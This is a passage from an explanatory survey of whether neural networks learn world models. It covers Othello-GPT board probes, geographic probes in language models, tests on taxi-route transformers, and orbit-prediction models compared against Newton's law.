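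The new coding also made editing much simpler. Nanda and colleagues captured a disc inside the network by adding the "mine" direction for that square to the activations, without any gradual adjustment. This reduced the average number of errors from 2.72 to 0.10. They could also erase a disc by adding the "empty" direction, which reduced the average from 2.73 to 0.02. According to *Agentic Large Language Models*, these results resolve the doubt about whether the probe had computed the board itself. They are also a reason to be cautious about negative results, since a probe can fail merely because the researcher's categories differ from those the network uses.

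Probes can also mislead by finding information that the network does not use. Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, trained smaller networks on Othello, including a single-layer one that still chose legal moves about 95% of the time. A linear probe could read most of the board from it, but editing this internal board had no effect on its moves. A four-layer network did use its internal board. In the full eight-layer network, edits to the last two layers had no effect, although probes work nearly perfectly there.

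### A bag of heuristics

Othello-GPT has to compute the current board from the whole list of moves more or less at once. It cannot update the board after every move, as a person following the game would, because each prediction passes through only eight layers and a game can last 60 moves.

In *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* (2024), Lin and colleagues proposed that the model computes the board state with many local rules. For instance, one neuron in the second layer becomes active if the opponent has just played A4 and there are discs on B4 and C4. It then pushes the representation of B4, C4 and D4 towards "theirs". This is often right, because a move to A4 often captures discs along that line. If the capture was in another direction, other neurons have to correct the mistake. The neuron also doesn't help with the neighbouring line that starts at A5.

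Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, searched for such rules systematically. For each neuron they fitted a decision tree, a short series of yes-or-no questions about the board that predicts how active the neuron will be. In one of the later layers, the trees predicted the activity of 913 of the 2,048 neurons well. To test whether these neurons do what the trees indicate, they switched off those that respond to one particular pattern, such as a diagonal capture that makes H3 legal. For squares outside the central area, the probability of the move then fell below 1% of its original value in 7.7% of cases, compared with 0.76% when a different pattern made the same move legal. The tenfold difference supports the trees, but 7.7% is a small share, so the network must have other ways of finding the move. Singh and colleagues also mention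 "flip" circuits, which carry changes of ownership forward through the game and do not consist of such rules.

The rules show that Othello-GPT's knowledge is less general than a person's, and some people take them as evidence that it has no world model. Someone who knows how to play can apply one capture rule anywhere and could play on a 100-square board without new lessons, whereas Othello-GPT has separate mechanisms for different parts of the board. One reply to Lin and colleagues' post suggests that this may be close to the best such an architecture can do.

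However, even clumsy rules can keep an accurate record of the board. Some of the network's rules update this record, and others read it to find legal moves. If the rules connected lists of moves directly to legal replies, researchers would have no entry for a single square to change, and there would be no reason to expect the network to respond correctly to boards that cannot occur in play. *MetaOthello* (2026), which describes a single transformer trained on several variants of Othello with different rules, provides some further support. For the classic game and one of the variants, the directions that encode the board were nearly the same, with a cosine similarity of about 0.95 (1 means identical) in early and later layers. This would be surprising if each game had its own unconnected set of rules.

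The heuristics matter more towards the end of the game. From about move 30, Nanda and colleagues found that the network sometimes had the legal moves right in an earlier layer than the board, and this became more common as the board filled up. Later in the game, it is more likely that every empty square is a legal move, so a cruder rule may be enough. Edits to the network's internal board still worked in these positions, reducing the average error from 1.99 to 0.11. The network therefore seems to use both the board and shortcuts. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, think such mixtures are typical of language models.

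### Applying the definition

Kenneth Li, who led the original Othello study, is also first author on the 2025 definition of a world model given earlier. In that definition's terms, the world w is the position on a real board, α(w) is the list of moves, f₁ is the first several layers of the network, φ(w) is the board in terms of "mine", "yours" and "empty", and g is the linear probe. The equation g(f₁(α(w))) = φ(w) holds for more than 99% of squares.

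The additional conditions do most of the work, because the equation alone is easy to satisfy:

- **Learned.** Whether a square is occupied fails this condition, because one can read it directly from the list of moves. Colour passes, since it depends on how all the captures interact.
- **Emergent.** The output must not already contain the model in a simple form. Othello-GPT outputs probabilities for the next move, and the handful of legal moves in a position leaves the colours of many discs open.
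- **Causal.** Changing the model should change the output accordingly, as the edits did.

Li and colleagues distinguish two degrees of the causal condition. A *causally complete* model determines the whole output. The Othello board could in principle do this, because it determines which moves are legal. The weaker degree requires only that the model determine some aspect of the output. Their example is a network trained on Amazon reviews, in which one neuron tracked whether the reviewer was pleased. Fixing that neuron's value made the generated text positive or negative but did not determine each character. Othello-GPT is close to causally complete in the first half of a game but falls short later. Li and colleagues describe it as a network with a world model that also uses "a variety of brittle heuristics".

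All of this concerns a world model in the weak sense, a map of the present position. Nanda and colleagues found hints of something more, since the network also encodes which discs the latest move turned over, and editing this feature changes its predictions. But the edits applied only to the last move in the list and tested only the next one, so they do not show that the network could start from an altered board and play several moves ahead, as a simulator could. Other researchers have tested the behaviour of Othello networks, looking at which move sequences they accept and how they adapt to new tasks. These tests are discussed below with the taxi routes and the planetary orbits.

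### Places and dates in language models

Othello is a small world with exact rules, and a network trained on it has nothing else to learn. *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (Gurnee and Tegmark, 2023) is the best-known attempt to find a comparable map in a real language model. Gurnee and Tegmark ran the names of 39,585 places through Meta's Llama-2 models, recorded the activations at the last token of each name, and trained a linear probe to predict latitude and longitude. They did the same with dates, such as the death years of 37,539 historical figures.

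They measured success by R², the share of the variation in the true values that the predictions account for. For the largest model, it was 0.91 for places around the world and 0.84 for years of death, but only 0.36 for places within New York City. Nonlinear probes were only slightly more accurate. In one of the smaller models, they found a neuron that tracks when songs, films and books came out. Fixing it at different values changed the decade the model predicted for a work. This is causal evidence, but it covers only dates and a few examples.

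Gurnee and Tegmark noticed that a probe could produce what looks like a map even if the model encoded only which country each place is in. The probe could learn each country's location from its training examples and put every place at the centre of its country, so the geography would be in the probe. To test this, they trained probes with one country left out. Predictions for places in that country became worse but remained much better than chance, and the probes tended to put them in the right direction but at the wrong position. Gurnee and Tegmark called this "weak evidence" that the model itself encodes space.

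A world model must also be learned. Li and colleagues use this study as an example of a representation that nobody has yet shown to meet that condition, because word counts contain rough geographical information. Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, made the missing comparison by giving the probe static word vectors instead of a language model's activations. These vectors are fixed lists of numbers that summarise which words each word tends to appear with. For names of several words, he averaged the vectors. He also tried vectors for whole Wikipedia articles, which distinguish between people or places with the same name. The table gives his results for places and people that have an article vector.

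| Input to the probe | R², latitude / longitude | Median error | R², year of death | Median error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged word vectors (GloVe) | 0.48 / 0.55 | 3,480 km | 0.54 | 175 years |
| Wikipedia article vectors | 0.79 / 0.79 | 2,448 km | 0.80 | 109 years |
| Activations of Llama-2-7B | 0.89 / 0.90 | 758 km | 0.82 | 84 years |

The vectors contain clues about where places are, though not their coordinates. Names of eastern places lie closer to British spellings such as "organising", and names of southern places lie closer to words such as "dengue". *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) proves that, in simple word-vector models, regularities in which words occur together produce geometric maps and timelines. Its predictions also hold for larger language models.

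The worry about countries was justified too. A predictor that used only each place's country, and always gave the average position of places there, would score 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude, better than Llama-2. When Barenholtz removed everything in the activations that indicated the country, R² fell to about zero. Within a country, the model's latitude predictions correlated only weakly with the true values (0.35), though the correlation for averaged word vectors was just 0.06. When he left out whole continents, every method did worse than guessing the average position of the places it had to locate.

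Whether Llama-2's map counts as learned depends on what one takes the raw input to be. The network adds a good deal if the input is only the name, because a probe on the vector for the name's last token has an R² of about 0.5 before any layer has processed it and 0.88 in the later layers. But much of the map is already in the word statistics of the whole training text, and if those are the input, the network mainly makes the map more precise. Barenholtz does not conclude that language models lack world models. He tested only fairly small models, did not consider causal evidence, and used article vectors that had the advantage of already distinguishing between places with the same name, such as Paris or Washington. Still, an accurate probe for places is much weaker evidence of a world model than an accurate probe for Othello discs, because word associations explain so much of the place probe's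 accuracy.

### Tracking a changing situation

Unlike a map of cities, an Othello board changes with every move. Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, looked for something like Othello-GPT's board state in general language models, including CodeLlama-13B and Llama-3.1-70B. Their texts describe the contents of seven boxes, then a series of changes, such as putting a watch into Box 1 or removing a jar from Box 2. The model then has to complete a sentence about what one box contains.

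At that point, linear probes on CodeLlama were nearly 90% accurate at detecting whether an object was in the box in question, where chance is about 50%. But probes for each object's location across all seven boxes were less than 30% accurate, where chance is about 12%. The model gathers the relevant facts from the text once it is clear which box they are needed for, rather than keeping a running record of the boxes. It handles removals with a kind of tag that suppresses the object's name for every box, not only the one it was removed from. From this, Tang and colleagues predicted new kinds of mistake, which the models then made.

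The difference from Othello-GPT probably comes from the task. Any disc may affect which moves are legal, so every prediction in Othello requires most of the board. A question about Box 1 can be answered without knowing what is in the other six boxes, and the model can always look back at the text. If so, training to predict produces a full representation of the state only where predictions consistently depend on it. The models in this study also had to answer immediately. Models that write out intermediate steps can keep a record of the state in their own text, where a probe of a single token's activations would not find it.

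Larger models sometimes act on what they represent. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes a model writing verse that encoded a word for the end of the second line before writing that line. When researchers suppressed or replaced the word, the model wrote a different line. A representation can also have only a weak influence on what a model does. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) reports an experiment in which researchers edited language models' internal representation of an opponent's strategy in repeated games. In about 70% of trials, the edit moved the model's play closer to how it would have played against an opponent with the edited strategy, which the researchers still considered a weak influence.

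## The taxi-route model that lacked a coherent map

Editing activations can show that a network uses a representation, but it requires access to the network's internals and some idea of what to look for. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) devised tests that use only a network's predictions. They trained transformers on taxi routes through Manhattan and checked whether the predictions were consistent with a single street map.

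Vafa and colleagues' version of the real map has 4,580 intersections and 9,846 street segments. Each training sequence gives a starting point, a destination, a list of compass directions such as north or south-west, and an end marker. One dataset contains 2.9 million routes, which are the shortest paths between the pickup and drop-off points of real taxi rides. Another contains 31 million "noisy" shortest paths, computed after randomly lengthening the streets, as traffic might. The last contains 91 million random walks, which choose every turn at random from the legal ones.

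The networks did very well by the usual measures. Almost 100% of the next turns they predicted were legal, and a linear probe could read the current intersection from their activations at least 91% of the time. For new pairs of places, 96% to 99% of the routes they produced were legal throughout. The network trained on shortest paths found the true shortest path for 97% of these pairs.

### Why a legal next turn proves little

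Vafa and colleagues illustrate the problem with a variant of Connect-4. Players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full, whether or not anyone gets four in a row, so any column with room left is a legal move. Suppose each column holds 1,000 discs, and a model ignores the game and always gives all seven columns the same probability. It can only go wrong when a column is full. If one counts every combination of column heights once, the share of boards without a full column is

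(1000/1001)⁷ ≈ 0.993.

The model therefore predicts a legal move in over 99% of states without representing anything about the board. Vafa and colleagues prove that a network whose next-move predictions were exactly right in every state would have recovered the rules completely. But a network that is nearly always right may still be far from recovering them.

### Compression and distinction

A better test looks further ahead. In the late 1950s John Myhill and Anil Nerode proved a theorem about systems with a finite number of states and fixed rules for moving between them. It implies that two states are really different only if some continuation is legal from one and not from the other. A map of six intersections with one-way streets shows how this works:

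```
A → B   F
↓   ↓   ↑
C → D → E
```

The only legal turn at both C and D is east, so a test of single turns cannot show whether a network has confused the two. A test of two turns in a row can, because "east, east" is legal from C but not from D. Going east from D leads to E, and the only way out of E is north.

A network has recovered the map if, after every route, it accepts exactly the continuations that are legal from the state where the route ends. In the main experiments, a network accepts a continuation if it gives each turn a probability above 1%. Two tests follow from this definition.

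The *compression* test uses two routes that end in the same state. From A, both "east, south" and "south, east" lead to D, so the network should accept the same continuations after either. Vafa and colleagues sampled 30 continuations after one route, checked them after the other, and counted any disagreement as a failure. In the Manhattan experiment, the state also included the destination, so both routes had the same destination.

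The *distinction* test uses routes that end in different states, such as "south" (to C) and "south, east" (to D). The network should accept "east, east" after the first route and reject it after the second. Recall is the share of the real differences that the network's predictions reproduce, and precision is the share of the differences in its predictions that are real. A network that treated C and D alike would have a recall of zero for this pair, even though every next turn it predicted was legal.

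| Training routes | Legal next turns | Compression | Distinction, precision | Distinction, recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Noisy shortest paths | 1.00 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The scores depend on the 1% threshold. For the random-walk network, lowering it to one in 10,000 raises compression to 0.79 and leaves recall at 0.97, a much better result than the table shows. At one in a million, compression reaches 0.99 but recall drops to 0.11, presumably because many illegal turns then pass the threshold too. For the networks trained on shortest paths, noisy or not, no threshold gave recall above 0.34.

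Vafa and colleagues also tried to draw the map implied by the random-walk network's routes. Their program used real streets wherever it could and added a false one only when a route required it. The resulting map includes streets labelled north-west that head east, and others that would need flyovers. For comparison, they took legal routes and changed turns at random to match the network's error rate. These routes produced a map much closer to the real one. They concluded that the networks were "very far from recovering the true street map of New York City". However, the comparison only rules out isolated mistakes as the explanation. A driver who has a perfect map but is wrong about which corner the car is on will also try to take streets that don't exist, and may do so several times in a row.

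### Detours

Vafa and colleagues then forced detours on the networks. At each turn, with a fixed probability, they replaced the network's choice with a random legal turn that still left a way to reach the destination. The table gives the share of routes that were still valid.

| Training routes | No detours | 1% of turns | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 0.99 | 0.69 | 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
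| Noisy shortest paths | 0.96 | 0.52 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Random walks | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.74 |

Shortest-path sequences average about 40 tokens, so with a 1% chance of a detour at each step, roughly a third of them would contain one. About the same share of routes failed at that rate, which suggests that a single detour was usually enough to make a route fail. The random-walk network was far more robust, though its success rate fell to 0.51 when three quarters of its turns were replaced with the legal turn it had assigned the lowest probability.

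The difference comes from the variety of the random walks, not from the size of the networks or the amount of training. A shortest path never includes a wrong turn, so a network trained on such paths has no examples of how to recover from one. The noisy-path and random-walk networks both had 1.5 billion parameters, and the noisy-path network processed more tokens in total because it went through its data five times and the random-walk network only once.

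The same pattern appeared when Vafa and colleagues tested the two Othello networks described above. The network trained on random games scored 0.98 for compression, 0.99 for distinction precision and 1.00 for recall, while the one trained on championship games scored 0.00, 0.65 and 0.27. When 10% of moves were replaced with random legal ones, 97% of the random-game network's games remained legal, compared with only 5% of the championship network's. The championship network's much smaller training set may again partly explain the gap. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (Balogh and Jelasity, 2026) proposes a similar test for chess, in which an adversary chooses legal moves that lead a network to predict an illegal one.

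### A good map and a lost driver

*World Modeling in Transformers* (Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas, 2026) is the main challenge to Vafa and colleagues' conclusion. Beckmann and colleagues examined the same random-walk network and, for each intersection, averaged its activations when the taxi was there. By comparing new activations with these averages, they could identify the taxi's position at least 90% of the time for 99.6% of intersections.

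The network also uses this information. In 200 test cases where the taxi was one turn from its destination, Beckmann and colleagues edited the activations to encode a different intersection, from which another turn was correct. The network then chose that turn 93% of the time, compared with 0% without the edit and 8% when they inserted a random intersection. In another experiment, they inserted an intersection, gave the network a turn, and checked which intersection's activation pattern grew most. For 76.6% of the streets, it was the intersection that the turn leads to. Unlike the Othello edits, this provides some evidence of a world model in the strong sense, though only one step ahead.

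Beckmann and colleagues found that the network fails because it stores thousands of intersections as overlapping patterns, so activating one partly activates others. When the signal for the true position is weak, the pattern for a wrong intersection can become stronger. This often doesn't lead to an illegal turn, because intersections with the same legal turns tend to have similar patterns. In the map-drawing test, 57% of illegal turns occurred at least 60 turns into a ride with at least 20 to go, although such positions made up only 5.4% of all positions in that test and 0.1% in ordinary rides.

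These results also suggest that the compression test measures how reliably the network tracks its position over a long ride more than whether it encodes that two routes end at the same intersection. Beckmann and colleagues inspected 146 pairs of routes, and in every pair the activations at the end of both routes encoded the correct shared intersection, even in the 94 pairs that failed the test. The failures arose later, in the continuations. Compression was 0.98 when the destination was one to four turns away, but 0.17 when it was 61 or more turns away. A high score can also be misleading, because two wrong predictions can agree with each other. Early in training, a smaller network scored 0.40 although fewer than 2% of its rides stayed on real streets.

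As a final check, they strengthened the signal for the correct position after every turn. The share of rides without illegal turns rose from 91.5% to 97.3%, and compression rose from 0.52 to 0.69. Success with adversarial detours rose only from 63% to 72%, so either the repair was incomplete or something else also goes wrong.

In the two networks trained on shortest paths, however, Beckmann and colleagues could reliably identify only 13% and 17% of intersections by the same method. A trained probe read the position correctly 92% of the time in the shortest-path network, but edits based on that probe produced the intended turn in only about a fifth of cases. Both networks did contain what Beckmann and colleagues call a goal compass, a representation of the destination's direction that steers the taxi when edited. This representation helps on familiar routes but does not indicate which streets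 exist.

The compression and distinction tests penalise a network for giving a pointless turn a probability below 1%, even though that is good prediction if no training route ever includes such a turn. This is a fair objection to those scores, but it does not explain the poor results after detours. After a detour, the taxi is at an ordinary intersection with an ordinary destination, so a network that tracked the state could continue as if the ride had started there.

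### Attempts at repair

Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025), in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, repeated the random-walk experiment with a narrower network, trained on six passes through the data. With ordinary next-token training, it scored 0.65 for compression and completed 85% of rides when 75% of turns were detours. Another copy, also trained to predict its own next internal vector from the current vector and the next turn, reached 0.71 and 95%. However, their test rides were easier than those of Vafa and colleagues, with destinations at most 50 turns away by the shortest path instead of 100. When Beckmann and colleagues ran both networks through the original tests, compression was 0.52 and 0.56, hardly better than the original network's 0.52. Both succeeded about 78% of the time with adversarial detours, up from 63%, so they did handle detours better,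 but mostly not because of the new objective.

Models trained on shortest-path data have proved harder to fix. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement*, trained networks on such data to predict up to eight tokens ahead, which raised compression only from 0.108 to 0.114. Tying the longer-range predictions to the network's later internal states raised it to 0.143, and success with 1% detours rose from 0.692 to 0.733, but distinction precision fell from 0.357 to 0.285.

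Predicting further ahead can also create a new kind of error. Zhong and colleagues trained a tiny model on two paths, A to C to E and B to D to E. When it had to predict two steps ahead, it also strengthened a nonexistent link from A to D, because D leads to E too. So far, changing the training objective has helped much less than changing the routes.

### People and larger models

None of these experiments tested people, so it is unclear whether people would pass. Many people who know a city well would probably draw a distorted map of it, and few could follow a list of 60 compass directions in their heads without losing their place. The networks have to follow directions this way, since they never see a street sign or a landmark. Losing one's place on a long ride is therefore weak evidence of a bad map, for a person or a network. But a taxi driver who could not continue after one closed street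 would not seem to know the city, and the networks trained on shortest paths usually failed this way.

It is also unclear how far the results extend to general language models, which train on much more varied data. Vafa and colleagues ran a version of the tests on several of them, using puzzles about three people in three seats. GPT-4 solved every puzzle whose clues fixed the arrangement. But when two sets of clues left the same arrangements open, it often judged a further clue to be possible after one set and impossible after the other. It scored only 0.21 for compression, and the highest score was 0.53, from Qwen 1.5 (110B). These models date from 2024 or earlier, and the puzzles test logical consistency, not knowledge of a place.

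## The planetary-orbit model and Newton's law

The taxi experiment tested whether a network's predictions fit a single street map, but the network only had to predict turns. Someone who understands a subject can usually apply that understanding to new problems. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested for this ability with planetary orbits, where the history of astronomy offers a clear example of how it differs from prediction alone.

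### What Newton added to Kepler

In the early seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler found that each planet moves around the Sun in an ellipse, with the Sun at one focus. His laws predict a planet's position very accurately, but they give no reason for the ellipse. Later that century, Isaac Newton proposed that any two bodies attract each other with a force

F = G m₁m₂ / r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. Together with Newton's laws of motion, this force produces Kepler's ellipses. It also explains the flight of a cannonball and the tides, and it allows engineers to launch a satellite to the Moon, as MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?* (2025) points out. For anyone who cares only about orbits, Vafa (2025) remarked in a thread about the research, Newton added little, because his predictions are the same as Kepler's.

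*A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) contrasts two ways to predict where Mars will appear in the sky. One fits smooth curves to its recorded longitude and latitude. The other, used in Kepler's model, works out where Earth and Mars are on their orbits and derives the direction from their positions. Kepler's model therefore already represents a state of the solar system, although it includes no forces.

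### Ten million solar systems

Vafa and colleagues simulated 10 million solar systems, each with one to ten planets, and recorded the positions of the star and planets every week or every six months. They left out the planets' pull on each other, which is tiny compared with the star's. To turn positions into tokens, they divided each axis into 7,000 bins, covering 50 astronomical units (AU, the distance from the Earth to the Sun) on either side of the centre. Each bin is about 2 million kilometres wide. They trained a transformer with 109 million adjustable numbers on the resulting 20 billion tokens.

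The model predicted planets' positions in new solar systems with an R² above 0.9999. Even 100 steps ahead, its mean squared error was about a thousandth of the error from assuming the planet had not moved.

Vafa and colleagues next *fine-tuned* the network, which means they trained it further on a small amount of data for a new task. They first trained it to predict the force on each of the eight planets in our solar system, supplying the true force at 1% of the points. The network predicted the forces poorly, although the task should have been easy because the force always points towards the Sun and rescaling the forces for each planet had removed the effect of the masses. As a control, they used a simple method that received the true state and based each prediction on the two most similar labelled examples. It predicted the forces well.

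In a larger test, they fine-tuned the network to predict the strength of the force in 10,000 solar systems. They took five samples of its predictions, which they call galaxies, and ran symbolic regression on each, a search for a short formula that fits a set of numbers. The true law and the formula for the second sample were:

- Newton: F ∝ m₁m₂ / r²
- Network: F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 × m₁))

The other four formulas were all different and equally nonsensical. Three of the five omit distance, and none includes both masses. The same search found Newton's law all five times when run on the control's predictions.

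Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network behaves as if it constructs a different law for each sample. That seems too strong, because the five samples were random draws from the same test set and the same fine-tuned network made all the predictions. More likely, the predictions followed no short formula, and the search fitted different chance patterns in each sample.

The comparison with the control was also somewhat unfair. A planet's own mass hardly affects its orbit, so the network could not work out that mass from the positions, whereas the control was given it directly. Vafa and colleagues partly made up for this by including two labelled forces from every test system in the fine-tuning data. They also trained another network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, where both masses can be worked out from the bodies' movements. The formula for this network was F ∝ m₁/eʳ, which is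 still not Newton's law, although the force at least falls with distance.

### The inductive bias probe

A network could fail to predict forces for reasons unrelated to its world model, so Vafa and colleagues also devised a more general test. It relies on *inductive bias*, the kind of rule a learner tends to adopt when little data leaves many rules open. The no-free-lunch theorem says that no learner outperforms any other on average across all possible rules, so one that learns well from a few examples must favour some rules over others. A network that has learned the Othello board should favour rules that depend on the board.

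For Othello, the test works as follows:

1. Give every board a random label, either 0 or 1.
2. Fine-tune a copy of the network on 100 move sequences, each with the label of the board it leads to.
3. Use this copy to label other sequences.
4. Repeat with new random labels until there are 100 fine-tuned copies.
5. Compare the labels for pairs of sequences across all the copies. Sequences that lead to the same board should get the same label. Those that lead to different boards should agree only as often as chance would have it.

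A board that was not among the examples has no correct label, so the test measures consistency rather than accuracy. Both scores run from 0 (uninformative) to 1 (perfect). They resemble the compression and distinction scores for the taxi routes, except that they concern new tasks rather than the task on which the network was trained.

Vafa and colleagues tested a transformer and four other kinds of network. Unlike the transformer, those four carry a running summary of the sequence from one move to the next.

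| Network | Legal next moves | Same board | Different boards | Different boards, same legal moves | Different boards, different legal moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RNN | 0.992 | 0.632 | 0.797 | 0.521 | 0.798 |
| LSTM | 0.996 | 0.563 | 0.610 | 0.519 | 0.610 |
| Transformer | 0.999 | 0.703 | 0.624 | 0.458 | 0.625 |
| Mamba | 0.999 | 0.682 | 0.728 | 0.485 | 0.729 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.999 | 0.653 | 0.694 | 0.553 | 0.694 |

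All five networks almost always chose legal moves, but their scores on the new tasks were far from perfect. One possible reason is that training to predict the next move does little to teach a network to distinguish boards that allow the same legal moves. The last two columns show that every network was more likely to confuse two such boards than two boards with different legal moves. Vafa and colleagues also fine-tuned a network to output the whole board. Even when it got some squares wrong, the board it produced often allowed exactly the right moves.

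The same thing happened in a much simpler world, a line of positions along which a token can move left, move right or stay put. Only the two ends restrict the next move, so a learner that considers one move at a time can't tell the positions in between apart. The networks did well with two or three positions and worse as the line grew. With five positions, the transformer scored only 0.483 for equal states and 0.677 for different ones.

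These results are compatible with the earlier finding that Othello-GPT has an internal representation of the board that affects its moves. A network can use a representation for the task it was trained on without using it to learn a new task from 100 examples.

The scores are hard to interpret on their own. A transformer with random weights scored 0.708 for equal boards and 0.843 for different ones, so the trained transformer did no better on the first and worse on the second. But the trained one was much better at learning a task that depends on the board. After fine-tuning, it correctly identified which colour had more discs 95.6% of the time, compared with 75.4% for the random one. Vafa and colleagues found that a ratio of the two scores correlated with performance on three such tasks, with correlations between 0.46 and 0.97. Still, the transformer had clearly learned something useful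 about the board in training that the probe did not detect.

For the orbits, the labels were numbers computed from the masses, relative positions and relative velocities. The fine-tuned copies often made similar predictions for very different states and different predictions for similar states.

### Large language models on the force task

Vafa and colleagues also tried the force task on three reasoning models from mid-2025: OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They gave each model 450 positions of a planet orbiting a sun at the origin, with an "outcome" for ten of them, and asked for the remaining outcomes without saying that these were forces. Most of the predictions for the five solar systems they tried were poor.

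The task is simple for anyone who thinks of gravity. The masses stay the same within one system, so the force is k/r² for some constant k, and a single labelled point is enough to find k. In the example prompt, the planet at (−26.06, −7.01) has an outcome of 2.908 × 10⁻⁵, which gives

k = 2.908 × 10⁻⁵ × (26.06² + 7.01²) ≈ 0.0212.

A second labelled point, at (−26.04, −7.08), gives the same value, so the answer for the last position, (−20.28, −15.66), should be about 3.2 × 10⁻⁵. All three models must have trained on text about Newton's law, because it is so common. Either they did not identify it as the relevant law, or they could not carry out hundreds of divisions correctly in one reply. The experiment was small, and the models are now well over a year old.

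In *Can LLMs accelerate science?*, the computer scientist Pavel Panchekha set a harder task, closer to the one Kepler faced. He simulated 30 years of daily observations of a sun and a Mars-like planet from an Earth-like one, removed the labels, and told ChatGPT Pro that the data came from a "nanocircuit" experiment. In 67 minutes, it reached a model equivalent to planets moving around the sun in circles, but it did not reach elliptical orbits. Panchekha allows that he may have made the task too hard by not revealing that the measurements were angles on a sphere, but his overall impression is that the task can be solved and was just beyond ChatGPT Pro.

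### Whether fine-tuning erased the physics

Fine-tuning changes the network, so it may destroy the knowledge it is supposed to reveal. In *The Observer Effect in World Models*, Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) repeated the orbit experiment but used a linear probe to read the force from the network without changing it. On 50 test sets unlike the training data, the probe's readings correlated at 0.91 with the true force, compared with 0.45 for a linear probe on the raw positions. When they fine-tuned the network as in the original experiment, its own force predictions correlated at 0.05.

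Internò and colleagues found that fine-tuning had weakened the network's encoding of speed and of distance from the star, but not of mass. They blame the narrow fine-tuning data, in which every star had the same mass. That could explain the failure on our own solar system. It fits the larger test less well, because Vafa and colleagues report that the stars in that test had masses drawn from 0.5 to 5 times the Sun's.

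The evidence for Newton's law in the unchanged network is also limited. The probe's readings were off by about 25% on average, and the formula Internò and colleagues extracted from them was 1/r² plus a leftover term. They did not edit the encoded force to see whether the predicted positions changed, so the network may encode something close to the force without using it.

Both results can be true, because the network may encode a good deal about forces and still fail to use that information when it learns a new task. The failure matters more for the question Vafa and colleagues asked, because Newton added a law that people could apply to new problems. If a network loses its information about forces when it is trained to predict them, it is a poor starting point for physics.

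### From ellipses to forces

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) argue that the network's design caused the failure, beginning with its use of 7,000 bins. Each bin is a separate token, which the network represents by a list of numbers that is random at first. Bins 3,500 and 3,501 are next to each other in space, but before training their lists are no more alike than those of bins 3,500 and 12. The network has to learn from the data which bins are neighbours.

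In the trained network that Vafa and colleagues had published, a linear probe could recover a bin's coordinate from these numbers with an R² of only about 0.86. A circular orbit came out as four fuzzy clouds. To see what affects this, Liu and colleagues trained small networks on sine waves and found that

1 − R² ≈ 0.52 × V^1.33 / D^1.15,

where V is the number of bins and D the number of training tokens. Doubling the number of bins therefore takes about 2.2 times as much data to reach the same quality.

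They argue that a network that represents space so poorly cannot compute distances, let alone forces. But the network predicted positions almost perfectly, so its later layers probably recover space much better than the token representations do. Poor token representations may make the physics harder to learn, but they can hardly be the whole explanation.

The alternative to tokens is to give the network the coordinates as ordinary numbers. Vafa and colleagues had tried this and found that it worked worse. Liu and colleagues traced the problem to accumulating errors, which soon put the predicted planet in the sun or far out in space. They fixed this by adding random noise to the past positions during training, so that the network learned to cope with imperfect inputs. With the right amount of noise, continuous coordinates worked better than tokens for every amount of data they tried.

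This network, which could use up to 100 past positions, was Keplerian. Linear probes recovered the lengths of the ellipse's axes and its orientation with an R² of about 0.998, but the force with only about 0.9. When Liu and colleagues limited the network to the last two positions, the R² was about 0.999 for the force and 0.9 for the ellipse. Limits between 2 and 100 positions gave intermediate results.

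Two positions are enough because Newton's law is *second-order*, meaning that it determines a planet's acceleration, the second derivative of its position. For a planet at position **r** relative to a star of mass M, the acceleration is −GM**r**/|**r**|³. Over a short time step Δt, one can also estimate the acceleration from three successive positions, as

[**r**(t + Δt) − 2**r**(t) + **r**(t − Δt)] / Δt².

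Setting the two equal and solving for the next position gives

**r**(t + Δt) ≈ 2**r**(t) − **r**(t − Δt) − Δt² GM **r**(t)/|**r**(t)|³.

The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, and the last pulls it towards the star. Suppose a planet is on a circular orbit of radius 1, with GM = 1 and Δt = 0.2, and has just moved from (0.980, −0.199) to (1, 0). A straight line would take it to (1.020, 0.199). The star's pull subtracts 0.04 from the first coordinate, giving (0.980, 0.199), which is correct to three decimal places.

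The same equation makes the probe's success less surprising. Apart from a constant factor, the force is nearly the next position minus twice the current one plus the previous one, a sum that a linear probe can compute. Any network that predicts the next position well and keeps the current and previous ones in its activations will therefore seem to encode the force's horizontal and vertical components. The probe also recovered the force's overall strength, which is not such a sum, so the result is not purely an artefact.

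### How much physics the designer has to know

Liu and colleagues trained both their Keplerian and their Newtonian networks to predict the next position, so learning by prediction does not prevent a network from representing forces. But a developer who chose the most accurate network would have chosen a Keplerian one. The Keplerian networks had longer contexts and predicted orbits more accurately, because an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise than a force computed from two.

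The simulated planets did not pull on each other, so every orbit was a perfect ellipse and the networks could predict them all with a Keplerian model, without Newton's law. A simulation that included the slight disturbances between real planets, or falling objects and moons, would contain motion that ellipses alone do not explain. Neither group trained on such data, but the taxi experiment suggests that it might help, since varied routes improved the network's map far more than new training objectives did.

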